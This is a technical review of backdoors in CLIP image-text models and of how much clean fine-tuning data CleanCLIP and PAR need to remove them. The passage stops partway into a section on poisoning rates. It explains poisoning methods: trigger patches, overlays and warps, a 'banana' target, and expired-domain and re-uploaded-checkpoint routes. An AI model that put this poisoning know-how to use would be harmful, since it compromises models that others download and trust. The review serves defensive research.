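# How much clean data, and what kind, it takes to remove a backdoor from a CLIP model

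## CLIP models, backdoors and how fine-tuning on clean pairs removes them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a type of machine-learning model that relates images to text. OpenAI introduced it in 2021 and trained the first models on 400 million captioned images from the web. Developers now use CLIP to search and sort images, and several chatbots that accept images, such as LLaVA, use its image component. Nobody checks web data by hand at that scale. An attacker who gets a few doctored images and captions into the data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose, but only when an image contains a particular pattern called the trigger.

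Training a new model from scratch on vetted data would solve the problem, but few users can afford it. The usual, cheaper repair is to fine-tune the finished model, which means training it a little further on a small set of clean image-caption pairs. How well this works depends on the clean pairs and how the training uses them.

### How CLIP learns and classifies

A CLIP model has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Both produce vectors with the same number of dimensions, and the model scales every vector to length one, so the inner product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. A value near 1 means the model treats an image and a caption as having the same meaning.

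Training works on batches of N image-caption pairs. Write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $v_i$ for the vector of its caption. The contrastive loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle u_j,v_j\rangle/t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle u_j,v_k\rangle/t}}+\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle u_k,v_k\rangle/t}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\langle u_j,v_k\rangle/t}}\right)$$

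The left-hand sum compares each image's similarity to its own caption with its similarity to the other captions in the batch. The right-hand sum does the same for each caption against all the images. The temperature $t$, which is learned during training, controls how much small differences in similarity affect the loss. Minimising the loss makes matched pairs more similar and mismatched pairs less similar.

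The formula contains no list of categories, but the trained model can still classify images. In zero-shot classification, the user writes a caption for each category ("a photo of a banana"), encodes the captions, and assigns a new image to the category whose caption vector is closest to the image's vector. *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective* (Verma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard version, which uses 80 sentence templates for each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a labelled image collection, and averages the text vectors for each class.

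Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly. Papers on CLIP backdoors nearly always measure it as zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. It depends heavily on the size of the pretraining set. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained models on Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of about 3 million image-caption pairs from the web, and reached roughly 19%. OpenAI's public model with the same kind of image encoder, a ResNet-50, reaches 59.6%. A loss of three points would be about 16% of the first figure but only 5% of the second.

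### How a few poisoned pairs plant a backdoor

To make a poisoned pair, the attacker adds the trigger to an ordinary image and replaces the caption with one that names the target label. Bansal and colleagues used a 16 by 16 pixel patch of random noise, placed at a random position, and captions such as "a photo of a banana". Banana has since become the usual target. This patch attack is called BadNet. In the Blended attack, the trigger is a faint layer of noise over the whole image, and in WaNet it is a slight warping of the image. A label-consistent attack adds the patch only to images whose captions already mention bananas and keeps the captions unchanged, so that a person checking the pairs would find no mismatch.

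The contrastive loss then pulls every triggered image towards a banana caption. These images have only the trigger in common, so the easiest way to lower the loss is to let the trigger outweigh everything else in the picture. Bansal and colleagues measured the squared distance between an image's vector and the vector of the same image with a Blended trigger. It averaged 0.4 (a cosine of 0.8) in a model trained on clean data and 1.62 (a cosine of about 0.2) in the poisoned model.

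Unlike an ordinary classifier, CLIP could also lower its loss by moving the text vector of the banana caption without changing the image encoder, and then the trigger would do nothing. Carlini and Terzis (2021), who were the first to backdoor models of this kind, avoided this problem in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* by pairing the triggered images with many different captions that mention the target. Changing how the image encoder responds to one patch is easier than changing the vectors of all those captions.

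The standard measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target label. Some authors exclude test images that really show the target, but with 1,000 classes this changes the ASR by at most 0.1 percentage points. Verma and colleagues consider a model clean if its ASR is 5% or less.

Very few poisoned pairs are enough to backdoor a CLIP model. Bansal and colleagues obtained an ASR of 95.26% with 75 poisoned pairs among 3 million (0.0025%), 98.1% with 300, and 99.94% with 1,500. Carlini and Terzis had reported only about 50% with 300 poisoned pairs, using the same dataset and the same type of image encoder. Several differences in set-up could explain the gap. Bansal's group trained for 64 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128, while Carlini and Terzis trained for 30 epochs in batches of 1,024.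 Bansal's group also used the same template for the poisoned captions as for the class descriptions at test time, whereas Carlini and Terzis deliberately took captions from the dataset itself. The template probably helped the attack a good deal, though neither study isolates its effect.

The number of poisoned pairs matters more than their share of the data. Carlini and Terzis kept the number at 300 while varying the training set from 50,000 to 3 million pairs, and the backdoor stayed about equally strong. With 75 poisoned pairs, it weakened once the set grew beyond roughly a million pairs. Larger models were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the trigger, one with 5 million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did. According to *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), ordinary supervised classifiers generally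 need 1% to 10% poisoned data, at least a hundred times the 0.01% that works on CLIP. Collecting more web data is therefore not a defence, at least up to the sizes tested here.

### Two ways a checkpoint becomes poisoned

A checkpoint is the file of weights that a developer publishes and others download. An attacker can plant a backdoor in it without access to the model, by poisoning some of the images and captions that a web crawler will collect for pretraining. One way is to buy expired domains that a dataset still points to. The developer then trains and publishes the model without knowing about the backdoor.

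A backdoor can also enter after pretraining, when someone downloads a good public model, fine-tunes it on data that includes poisoned pairs, and uploads the result as the original or an improved version. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP model, pretrained on 400 million pairs, using 500,000 CC3M pairs, of which 1,500 were poisoned. They trained for five epochs at a low learning rate. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 94.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 59.6% to 58.4%, a drop an ordinary user would not notice.

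Most later experiments use this recipe, largely because it takes little compute. Singh, Croce and Hein (2024), in *Perturb and Recover*, fine-tuned OpenAI models on about 400,000 CC3M pairs with 2,000 poisoned ones. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes 500,000 pairs with 1,500 poisoned ones, also with "banana" as the target label. Researchers often treat such models as stand-ins for ones poisoned during pretraining, but the match is somewhat imperfect because the poisoning rate is 0.3% to 0.5%, while from-scratch experiments typically use 0.05%.

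Cleaning also affects accuracy differently in the two cases. Verma and colleagues trained poisoned models from scratch with the contrastive loss, and cleaning them to an ASR of 5% or less did not reduce their accuracy (16.00% before and 16.49% after on 3 million pairs, 23.76% and 24.04% on 6 million). A public checkpoint they had poisoned by fine-tuning lost 17% of its accuracy when cleaned to the same ASR.

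Another reason for caution about re-uploaded models is that whoever fine-tunes a model controls the loss, the learning rate and the trigger, while most of these experiments let the attacker only poison the data. BadCLIP is an exception, because it tunes the trigger patch against the specific model and keeps the weights close to the original while planting the backdoor. A determined uploader could well plant a backdoor that is harder to remove than one made with the standard recipe.

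### Why clean data has so little hold on a backdoor

A defender who knew the trigger could easily remove the backdoor by stamping the trigger on some images, keeping their true captions, and training until the model ignores it. But the defender normally does not know the trigger, and the clean set contains no triggered images. The faulty behaviour therefore never appears during fine-tuning or contributes to the loss, so the model can only forget it as a side effect of other changes.

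*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) showed years before CLIP that fine-tuning on clean data can leave a backdoor in place. It studied backdoored networks for face, speech and traffic-sign recognition and found neurons that respond to the trigger but stay dormant on clean inputs. Fine-tuning changes a weight only to the extent that the weight affects the output on the training data, so it leaves the weights of dormant neurons unchanged and the backdoor remains. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the attack's success rate only from 99% to 92% on the traffic-sign network and from 77% to 44% on the speech network. *BAN* (2024) also attributes the weakness of clean fine-tuning to the fact that clean data does not activate the backdoor.

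The dormant-neuron account is incomplete. On the face-recognition network, the same fine-tuning reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* (2020) presents networks in which clean inputs activate the backdoor neurons when the attacker trains with different settings, and Liu and colleagues themselves built an attack that puts the clean and malicious behaviour in the same neurons. The effect of ordinary fine-tuning therefore varies from model to model, and a user cannot tell in advance how well it will work.

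More clean data does not necessarily help either. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned models on all the available clean data, to rule out a shortage of data as the reason backdoors survive. The models often stayed in what the paper calls a "backdoor region", where the loss on clean data is low and the backdoor still works. Moving the weights further from their starting point lowered the attack success rate. Both main cleaning methods for CLIP in effect force such a move without ruining the model.

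### What the clean pairs do in CleanCLIP

CleanCLIP, the method of Bansal and colleagues, keeps the contrastive loss and adds a self-matching loss that treats images and captions separately. For each clean image the method makes an altered copy with AutoAugment, a package of strong image distortions, and for each caption an altered copy with simple text edits. Writing $\tilde{u}_i$ and $\tilde{v}_i$ for the vectors of the copies, the added term is

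$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle u_j,\tilde{u}_j\rangle/t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle u_j,\tilde{u}_k\rangle/t}}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\langle v_j,\tilde{v}_j\rangle/t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{\langle v_j,\tilde{v}_k\rangle/t}}\right)$$

and the full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$$

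with both weights set to 1 by default.

This term has the same form as the contrastive loss, except that each image has to match a distorted copy of itself and each caption an edited copy of itself. It doesn't compare images with captions. It rearranges the image vectors according to what the images show, and the text vectors according to what the captions say. Because the two encoders shift independently, the old links between them weaken, including the link between the trigger and the word "banana".

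The self-matching loss uses the clean images and captions separately, so shuffling the pairs would make no difference to it. The contrastive loss depends on the correct pairing, because it restores the link between each image and the right text. The clean set contains no triggered images, so fine-tuning on it does not restore the link between the trigger and its target.

Bansal and colleagues dropped one loss at a time to test how much the result depends on combining them. They cleaned models pretrained on CC3M with 1,500 poisoned pairs by fine-tuning for ten epochs on 100,000 clean pairs. Each cell gives the ASR and then the clean accuracy, in per cent.

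| Loss during cleaning | BadNet | Blended | WaNet | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 99.9 / 19.1 | 99.5 / 18.3 | 99.2 / 18.8 | 83.6 / 19.3 |
| Contrastive only | 99.8 / 18.5 | 99.0 / 17.8 | 98.0 / 17.9 | 70.1 / 18.4 |
| Self-matching only | 0.9 / 13.1 | 0.5 / 11.1 | 0.0 / 12.8 | 0.9 / 13.4 |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 18.1 | 0.1 / 18.7 | 11.1 / 19.0 |

Fine-tuning on 100,000 clean pairs with the contrastive loss alone leaves the attack success rate (ASR) of the BadNet patch at 99.8%. The self-matching loss alone removes the backdoor but cuts accuracy by about a third, because it also weakens the ordinary links between images and captions. Using both losses lowers the ASR to 10.5% and keeps nearly full accuracy. All three runs used the same number of clean pairs, so the difference came from the training objective.

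Verma and colleagues repeated the ablation on models pretrained on 3 million and 6 million pairs, again with 100,000 clean pairs and with up to 14 learning rates per experiment. Neither loss worked alone, and the combination worked only on models pretrained with just the contrastive loss. Many developers now add a self-matching loss to pretraining because it improves accuracy. On such models, CleanCLIP brought the ASR to 5% only by lowering accuracy from 17.04% to 14.16% with 3 million pretraining pairs and from 23.86% to 13.05% with 6 million. The same clean set can therefore repair one model and greatly reduce the accuracy of another that was pretrained differently, and a person who downloads a checkpoint may not know how it was pretrained.

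Researchers also disagree about why CleanCLIP works. Bansal and colleagues raised the weight $\beta$ on the self-matching loss from 0.5 to 8 against the Blended trigger. The ASR fell steadily while accuracy barely changed, which suggests that this loss removes the backdoor. Singh and colleagues tested structured triggers, which use regular shapes or text instead of the usual random noise. Against a striped patch, raising the weight as high as 1,000 hardly changed the ASR. Raising the learning rate did reduce it, from 89.1% at 0.00001 to 62.3% at 0.00002 and 16.8% at 0.00003, while accuracy fell from 55.5% to 49.8%. They conclude that CleanCLIP works by moving the weights away from those of the poisoned model, and that the self-matching loss contributes nothing.

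That conclusion is too strong, because adding the self-matching loss in the ablation above cut the BadNet ASR from 99.8% to 10.5%. It also doesn't fit another experiment by Singh and colleagues, who added stripes to CleanCLIP's set of distortions. The ASR of a striped overlay fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, while that of a text watermark only fell from 42.4% to 34.6%. The self-matching loss evidently helps remove a backdoor when the distortions resemble the trigger. AutoAugment's distortions resemble random noise but not stripes or watermarks. For triggers they don't resemble, the learning rate accounts for most of the removal, and the model loses accuracy as a result.

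### What the clean pairs do in PAR

PAR (Perturb and Recover), the method of Singh and colleagues, drops the strong distortions and makes the move away from the poisoned model an explicit goal. It keeps a frozen copy of the poisoned model for reference. Let $u_i^P$ and $v_i^P$ be the vectors that this copy gives to image $i$ and caption $i$. For each batch PAR computes how far the model has moved:

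$$S_{\text{img}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|u_i-u_i^P\|^2, \qquad S_{\text{txt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|v_i-v_i^P\|^2$$

A perturbation term averages the two distances, each of which counts only while it is at or below a threshold $\tau$ (the symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{I}[S_{\text{img}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{img}} + \mathbb{I}[S_{\text{txt}}\le\tau]\,S_{\text{txt}}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}}$$

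Because of the minus sign, training lowers the total loss by increasing the distances. Once both exceed $\tau$, the perturbation term vanishes. Only the contrastive loss remains, and it restores the match between images and captions. If the model drifts back towards its poisoned state, the perturbation term takes effect again.

All vectors have length one, so each squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine and lies between 0 and 4. Singh and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2.15, which corresponds to an average cosine of about −0.08. On average, a clean image's vector therefore ends up at slightly more than a right angle to its vector in the poisoned model. During training, the contrastive loss rises sharply as the vectors move away from their original positions, then falls once the distance reaches the threshold. The ASR drops in both phases.

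PAR also uses the clean pairs in two ways. It measures distance from the poisoned model on the separate images and captions, and it uses the pairings to guide recovery. Moving away from the poisoned model is not mathematically guaranteed to remove the backdoor. The contrastive loss depends only on the angles between image vectors and caption vectors, so a model that reversed every vector in both encoders would be at the maximum distance of 4 from its poisoned state but have the same contrastive loss and a fully working backdoor. PAR relies on the expectation that training will not find such a solution, and the evidence for that is experimental.

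The evidence is good but uneven. Singh and colleagues compared the two methods' attack success rates (ASRs, in per cent) on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, using 250,000 clean pairs. They tuned PAR's threshold so that both methods would end at about the same clean accuracy, roughly 53%, down from 57% to 59% before cleaning.

| Trigger | Before cleaning | CleanCLIP | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch (BadNet) | 99.2 | 14.5 | 6.3 |
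| Striped patch | 99.8 | 62.3 | 42.4 |
| Noise overlay (Blended) | 99.4 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Striped overlay | 95.6 | 61.8 | 0.1 |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7 | 48.7 | 10.3 |
| Text watermark | 95.6 | 42.4 | 18.1 |
| Optimised patch (BadCLIP) | 98.8 | 40.1 | 30.4 |

PAR does better on every row, but the striped patch still works on four images in ten. Part of PAR's advantage comes from training choices other than its loss. Its learning rate starts high and then falls. When Singh and colleagues ran PAR with CleanCLIP's schedule instead, the ASR of the striped overlay was 25.4%, far above the 0.1% in the table but still well below CleanCLIP's 61.8%. PAR also distorts images mildly, by adding a little Gaussian noise and erasing a small patch. With the erasing but not the noise, the ASR of the striped overlay was 18.7%.

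PAR lowered clean accuracy from 59.6% to 54.3% even on a public model that nobody had poisoned. A user who cannot tell whether a checkpoint is poisoned would therefore lose about five points by applying PAR, even if the checkpoint has no backdoor.

### The budgets these methods assume

For models pretrained on 3 million pairs, Bansal and colleagues assume a clean set of 100,000 pairs, or 3.3% of the pretraining data. Verma and colleagues use the same number for models pretrained on 3 million and on 6 million pairs. For OpenAI's models the usual clean set is 250,000 pairs, which Singh and colleagues put at 1/1600 of the 400 million pretraining pairs. With a clean set of that size, CleanCLIP cut the attack success rate on Bansal and colleagues' re-poisoned public model from 94.6% to 17%, with a clean accuracy of 57%.

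The clean set is 1/1600 the size of the 400 million pretraining pairs, but the poison in these models came from a fine-tuning set of only 400,000 or 500,000 pairs. The clean set is therefore at least half as large as the data that carried the backdoor. None of these experiments tested cleaning a model that was poisoned during pretraining, which is the most worrying case when training data is scraped from the web.

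The clean pairs in these standard set-ups come from CC3M, as the poisoned ones do. Bansal and colleagues assume that the copy they downloaded in January 2022 was free of poison. A user with a suspect checkpoint may have far fewer than 100,000 trusted pairs, pairs of a quite different kind, or a set that still contains a few poisoned examples. Whether cleaning still works is a separate question in each case, and the first is how few clean pairs are enough.

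## Experiments that vary the number of clean pairs

Bansal and colleagues and Singh and colleagues each cleaned the same poisoned models with clean sets of several sizes. Larger sets generally removed more of the backdoor, though the gain varied a lot between triggers. Neither study shows whether the extra pairs caused the improvement, because a larger set usually also means a longer training run, which may weaken the backdoor by itself. The distinction matters to a user with only a few thousand trusted pairs, who can train for longer far more easily than they can get more trusted data.

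### CleanCLIP with 10,000 to 100,000 pairs

Bansal and colleagues took the poisoned CC3M models from their ablation, one per trigger, and applied CleanCLIP with 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 clean pairs from CC3M. These amounts are 0.3%, 1.7% and 3.3% of the pretraining data. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) and then the clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Trigger | Before cleaning | 10,000 pairs | 50,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
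|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (noise patch) | 99.9 / 19.1 | 53.0 / 18.7 | 50.3 / 18.4 | 10.5 / 18.1 |
| Blended (noise overlay) | 99.5 / 18.3 | 5.9 / 18.0 | 1.7 / 18.3 | 7.2 / 18.1 |
| WaNet (warping) | 99.2 / 18.8 | 0.2 / 18.2 | 0.0 / 18.8 | 0.1 / 18.7 |
| Label-consistent (noise patch) | 83.6 / 19.3 | 27.5 / 19.0 | 20.3 / 18.8 | 11.1 / 19.0 |
| Average | 95.5 / 18.9 | 21.7 / 18.5 | 18.1 / 18.6 | 7.2 / 18.5 |

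The triggers respond quite differently to more clean data, although the average suggests steady improvement. Using 10,000 pairs removed WaNet and nearly removed Blended, but the two patch attacks were much harder to remove. Between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs, the average ASR fell by 11 points, 10 of which came from the BadNet patch. Bansal and colleagues conclude that visible patches are harder to remove from models than faint changes to the whole image, even though a person would notice the patch first.

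The small differences in this table mean little. The ASR of the Blended trigger is higher with 100,000 pairs (7.2%) than with 10,000, but the main comparison in the same paper gives 9.8% for what appears to be the same 100,000-pair set-up. The 3-point gap for BadNet between 10,000 and 50,000 pairs is hardly larger than that 2.6-point discrepancy. BadNet's drop from 50% to 10% between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs is too large to dismiss in this way, but it is odd that doubling the data had such a large effect when the previous fivefold increase barely changed the ASR. With one figure per cell, we can't tell whether BadNet has a real threshold somewhere above 50,000 pairs or whether one run went unusually well or badly.

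Clean accuracy averaged about 18.5% for all three sizes. Cleaning a model like this with 10,000 pairs would therefore give about the same accuracy as the other two sizes, but might leave a backdoor that works half the time.

Bansal and colleagues advise users with little clean data to put more weight on the self-matching loss. Their evidence doesn't test this advice, because it comes from runs with 100,000 pairs against the Blended trigger, which 10,000 pairs almost remove at the default weight. With 100,000 pairs against the BadNet patch, raising the weight from 1 to 8 lowered the ASR only from 10.5% to 7.7%. It is unknown whether a higher weight would remove the backdoor in the 10,000-pair run, where the patch still worked 53% of the time.

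### PAR with 50,000 to 250,000 pairs

Singh and colleagues ran their sweep on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, which they had poisoned by fine-tuning. They tested two of their structured triggers, a striped patch and a striped overlay, and cleaned with 50,000, 100,000 and 250,000 CC3M pairs. Each cell again gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy.

| Clean pairs | Striped patch | Striped overlay |
|---|---|---|
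| None (poisoned model) | 99.8 / 57.6 | 95.6 / 57.6 |
| 50,000 | 76.8 / 48.4 | 13.4 / 48.4 |
| 100,000 | 56.0 / 48.8 | 0.5 / 48.1 |
| 250,000 | 42.4 / 53.0 | 0.1 / 53.5 |

Here too, the patch was much harder to remove than the overlay. Singh and colleagues describe PAR as already effective with 100,000 pairs against the patch and 50,000 against the overlay. That is fair for the overlay if an attack success rate of 13.4% counts as effective. It is generous for the patch, because an attacker who can still trigger the backdoor on 56% of images has lost little of practical value. PAR meets the 5% standard that Verma and colleagues use against the overlay at 100,000 pairs, but doesn't meet it against the patch at any size.

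Singh and colleagues repeated the 250,000-pair runs three times, which shows roughly how much the results vary by chance. The standard deviation of the ASR was 6.1 points for the striped patch and 0.1 for the striped overlay. For the patch, the gap between 100,000 and 250,000 pairs is 13.6 points, a little over two standard deviations, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 34-point gap between 50,000 and 250,000 pairs is far too large to be due to chance.

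Unlike CleanCLIP on the small CC3M models, PAR lost more accuracy when it had fewer clean pairs. The model lost 4 to 5 points with 250,000 pairs and about 9 with 50,000 or 100,000. One likely reason is that PAR pushes the model the same distance from its poisoned state whatever the size of the clean set, and training with the contrastive loss then has fewer pairs from which to restore the match between images and captions. Lowering PAR's distance threshold would keep more accuracy but leave more of the backdoor in place. For the patch, the smaller sets already did worse on both accuracy and backdoor removal.

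The sweep also tests how well the model finds the right caption for a photograph from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The clean score is the percentage of photographs for which a correct caption is among the model's top five. The model with the striped patch scored 73.1% before cleaning, 69.3% after cleaning with 50,000 pairs, 66.6% with 100,000 and 70.2% with 250,000. The model with the striped overlay scored 68.7%, 65.6% and 70.7% after cleaning with the same numbers of pairs. Both models' retrieval scores were about 3 points lower with 100,000 pairs than with 50,000, a much larger difference than the run-to-run spread of 0.1 to 0.2 points at 250,000 pairs.

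Doubling the clean data seems unlikely to make a model worse, so something else may have differed between the runs, such as their length or how far the weights moved. In retrieval, the patch put the target among the top five captions for 64.4% of images after cleaning with 50,000 pairs, 22.0% with 100,000 and 20.9% with 250,000. By this measure, 100,000 pairs weakened the backdoor nearly as much as 250,000, while on ImageNet the larger set was clearly better.

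### Whether the extra pairs or the extra training did the work

Training changes a model's weights once for every batch. Each such change is an update. With $n$ clean pairs, batches of $B$ pairs and $E$ epochs, the number of updates is

$$U = \frac{E\,n}{B}$$

If the number of epochs and the batch size stay the same, ten times the pairs means ten times the updates. Bansal and colleagues give ten epochs and batches of 64 as their defaults, and mention no exception for the experiments that vary the number of pairs. With those settings, the model cleaned with 10,000 pairs received about 1,560 updates, the one with 50,000 about 7,800, and the one with 100,000 about 15,600. The models in the CleanCLIP results table therefore differ in both the number of clean pairs and the number of updates.

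The same doubt applies to PAR. Singh and colleagues do not state how many epochs they used for the smaller sets. Their standard run takes ten epochs over 250,000 pairs in batches of 2,048, or about 1,220 updates, and their training curves span about 1,200. If they kept to ten epochs, the 100,000-pair run had about 490 updates and the 50,000-pair run about 240.

Such a short run could explain the loss of accuracy. PAR's learning rate (the size of each step) is close to zero by the end of the run, so the model has to recover its accuracy before then, and 240 updates may not be enough.

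#### What changes when the number of pairs stays fixed

Singh and colleagues tuned CleanCLIP before comparing it with PAR. The tuning runs all used the same 250,000 pairs and the same model with the striped patch, so they show how much the training schedule can do without new data. The update counts in the table come from the formula above.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Epochs | Updates | ASR | Clean accuracy |
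|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 256 | 5 | 4,900 | 89.1 | 55.5 |
| 0.00002 | 512 | 5 | 2,400 | 79.3 | 54.6 |
| 0.00002 | 256 | 5 | 4,900 | 62.3 | 53.0 |
| 0.00002 | 256 | 10 | 9,800 | 33.0 | 49.7 |
| 0.00003 | 256 | 5 | 4,900 | 16.8 | 49.8 |

At a learning rate of 0.00002, increasing the number of updates from 2,400 to 9,800 cut the ASR from 79.3% to 33.0%, a fall of 46 points. In the CleanCLIP sweep above, using ten times as many pairs and ten times as many updates cut the BadNet ASR by 43 points. Extra updates alone can therefore produce a drop as large as the one that seemed to come from extra pairs in the sweep.

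Tripling the learning rate, while keeping the same pairs and number of updates, had an even stronger effect. The runs in the last two rows reached nearly the same clean accuracy, but the shorter run, which used a higher learning rate, left half as much of the backdoor as the longer one.

Both results fit the view that CleanCLIP works largely by moving the weights away from the poisoned model. These runs use AdamW, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, so the learning rate times the number of updates gives a crude upper limit on how far a weight can move. This product is about 0.05 for the first two rows, 0.10 for the third, 0.20 for the fourth and 0.15 for the fifth. The ASR falls as the product rises, except that the fifth row has a lower ASR than the fourth. Accuracy falls along with the ASR.

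These runs don't prove that the number of updates explains the results of the CleanCLIP sweep by Bansal and colleagues, because they use a different trigger and a much stronger model, and changing the batch size also changes how many mismatched captions the model compares with each image. The accuracy results also count against that explanation. Extra updates lowered the OpenAI model's accuracy by 5 points, whereas in the CleanCLIP sweep the ASR fell with no loss of accuracy. More varied data may remove a backdoor with less loss of accuracy. The difference could also come from the small models used in the sweep, since Verma and colleagues also cleaned CC3M models of this kind without any loss.

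The number of distinct pairs probably matters too. A model that sees the same 10,000 pairs a hundred times can memorize which caption belongs to which image. The contrastive loss on those pairs then approaches zero, and training on them no longer improves the model on other images. PAR depends on that loss to restore accuracy, so the model would probably recover less accuracy on other images than on the clean set. The lower ImageNet accuracy with 50,000 and 100,000 pairs is equally consistent with this explanation and with the shorter training run.

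#### The experiment that would separate them

An experiment could separate the two by changing the number of distinct pairs while keeping the number of updates, the batch size and the learning-rate schedule fixed. For CleanCLIP with its default batch size, about 15,600 updates would take 100 epochs over 10,000 pairs, 20 epochs over 50,000 or 10 epochs over 100,000. If the BadNet ASR were near 10% in all three runs, the sweep would have measured the effect of training time, and a user with 10,000 pairs would only need to train longer. If the 10,000-pair run stayed near 50%, or reached 10% only by losing accuracy, the number of distinct pairs would matter independently of training time.

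Such a test should use a patch trigger, because 10,000 pairs already remove WaNet and most of Blended. It also needs several runs per size, because Singh and colleagues found a spread of 6 points for their patch. The test would not take much computing. Each run would need as much as an ordinary cleaning run with 100,000 pairs, and Singh and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning takes a hundred to a thousand times less computing than training from scratch.

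Verma and colleagues used a design fairly close to this one, but only on models pretrained with both the contrastive and the self-matching loss, which are the hardest to clean. Their standard cleaning run uses 100,000 pairs, batches of 128 and 20 epochs, which again makes about 15,600 updates. In one variation they doubled the clean set, and in another they kept the 100,000 pairs and trained for up to 100 epochs, or about 78,000 updates. Both changes slightly improved the trade-off between accuracy and ASR, but neither removed the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy.

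The 100-epoch runs change only the length of training, and five times as many updates on the same pairs didn't help enough. The effect of more clean data is harder to interpret, because doubling the set also doubles the updates unless the number of epochs falls. For these models the obstacle evidently lies in how they were pretrained, and neither more data nor longer training on this scale overcomes it. These runs do not test whether more data or longer training improves the cleaning of ordinary contrastive models, for which cleaning does work, although that answer would help most users.

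Training for longer can also make some models worse. Verma and colleagues followed individual runs epoch by epoch. Models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone moved smoothly towards high accuracy and a low ASR and stayed there. Models pretrained with both losses reached their best state partway through, and further epochs could lower accuracy and raise the ASR again.

### The same number of pairs on different models

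The numbers from these sweeps would not carry over to other models even if the sweeps measured the effect of pairs perfectly. Three groups have used CleanCLIP to remove a noise-patch backdoor from a public OpenAI checkpoint that they had poisoned by fine-tuning, and their results depend little on the size of the clean set.

With 250,000 pairs and a very low learning rate of 0.000001, Bansal and colleagues brought the ASR down to 17% and lost only 1.4 points of accuracy. Singh and colleagues used the same number of pairs with a learning rate twenty times higher, reaching an ASR of 14.5% and losing 4.5 points of accuracy. Verma and colleagues used the fewest pairs, 100,000, and reached the lowest ASR, 5% or less, but they also lost the most accuracy, which fell from about 60% to about 50% (a relative drop of 17%).

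The three attacks used different learning rates and poisoning rates. Verma and colleagues poisoned 0.05% of their fine-tuning data, Bansal and colleagues 0.3% and Singh and colleagues 0.5%. But the main difference seems to be how aggressively each group cleaned the model. Bansal and colleagues also reached a lower ASR with 100,000 pairs on their small CC3M model (10.5%) than with 2.5 times as many on the OpenAI model.

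#### Larger and different encoders

Singh and colleagues kept the clean set at 250,000 pairs and changed the model. Besides the ResNet-50, they tested two OpenAI models, ViT-B/32 and the larger ViT-L/14. The image encoders in both are vision transformers (ViT), a newer type of network that processes an image as a grid of small tiles. They also tested SigLIP, a relative of CLIP trained with a different matching loss. The table gives the ASR after cleaning, in per cent. Before cleaning, every poisoned model had an ASR of at least 99%, except the ResNet-50 with the watermark, which had 95.6%.

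| Image encoder | Striped patch, CleanCLIP | Striped patch, PAR | Text watermark, CleanCLIP | Text watermark, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62.3 | 42.4 | 42.4 | 18.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 86.8 | 50.1 | 62.9 | 37.3 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 56.8 | 36.6 | 87.6 | 30.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | 84.5 | 0.0 | 83.4 | 17.0 |

On ViT-L/14, the size that many chatbots with image input use, CleanCLIP left more than 80% of both backdoors and still lowered accuracy by about 5 points. PAR removed the striped-patch backdoor completely and most of the watermark backdoor, but it lowered accuracy by about 8 points, so part of its advantage comes from a larger loss of accuracy. Singh and colleagues also poisoned this model more heavily, at a rate of 1% and for eight epochs instead of five, because five epochs didn't produce a strong enough backdoor.

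ViT-L/14, the larger model, needed smaller batches, so they trained it for fewer epochs, explicitly to keep the number of updates about the same. They evidently think the number of updates should be held constant when comparing models, and the sweep over clean-set size would have benefited from doing the same.

The order of difficulty also changes from one encoder to the next. After CleanCLIP with 250,000 pairs, the striped overlay still had an ASR of 61.8% on the ResNet-50 but only 15.2% on ViT-B/32, while the triangle overlay had 48.7% on the ResNet-50 and 91.4% on ViT-B/32. A budget that is sufficient for a given trigger on one encoder is therefore a poor guide to the budget needed on another.

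#### The share of poisoned data

The amount of poisoned data in pretraining also affects how well a given clean set removes the backdoor. Using the BadNet patch and 100,000 clean pairs, Bansal and colleagues first varied the number of poisoned pairs among 3 million pretraining pairs, then kept 1,500 poisoned pairs and pretrained on less data. The results of both experiments follow a consistent trend when ordered by poisoning rate.

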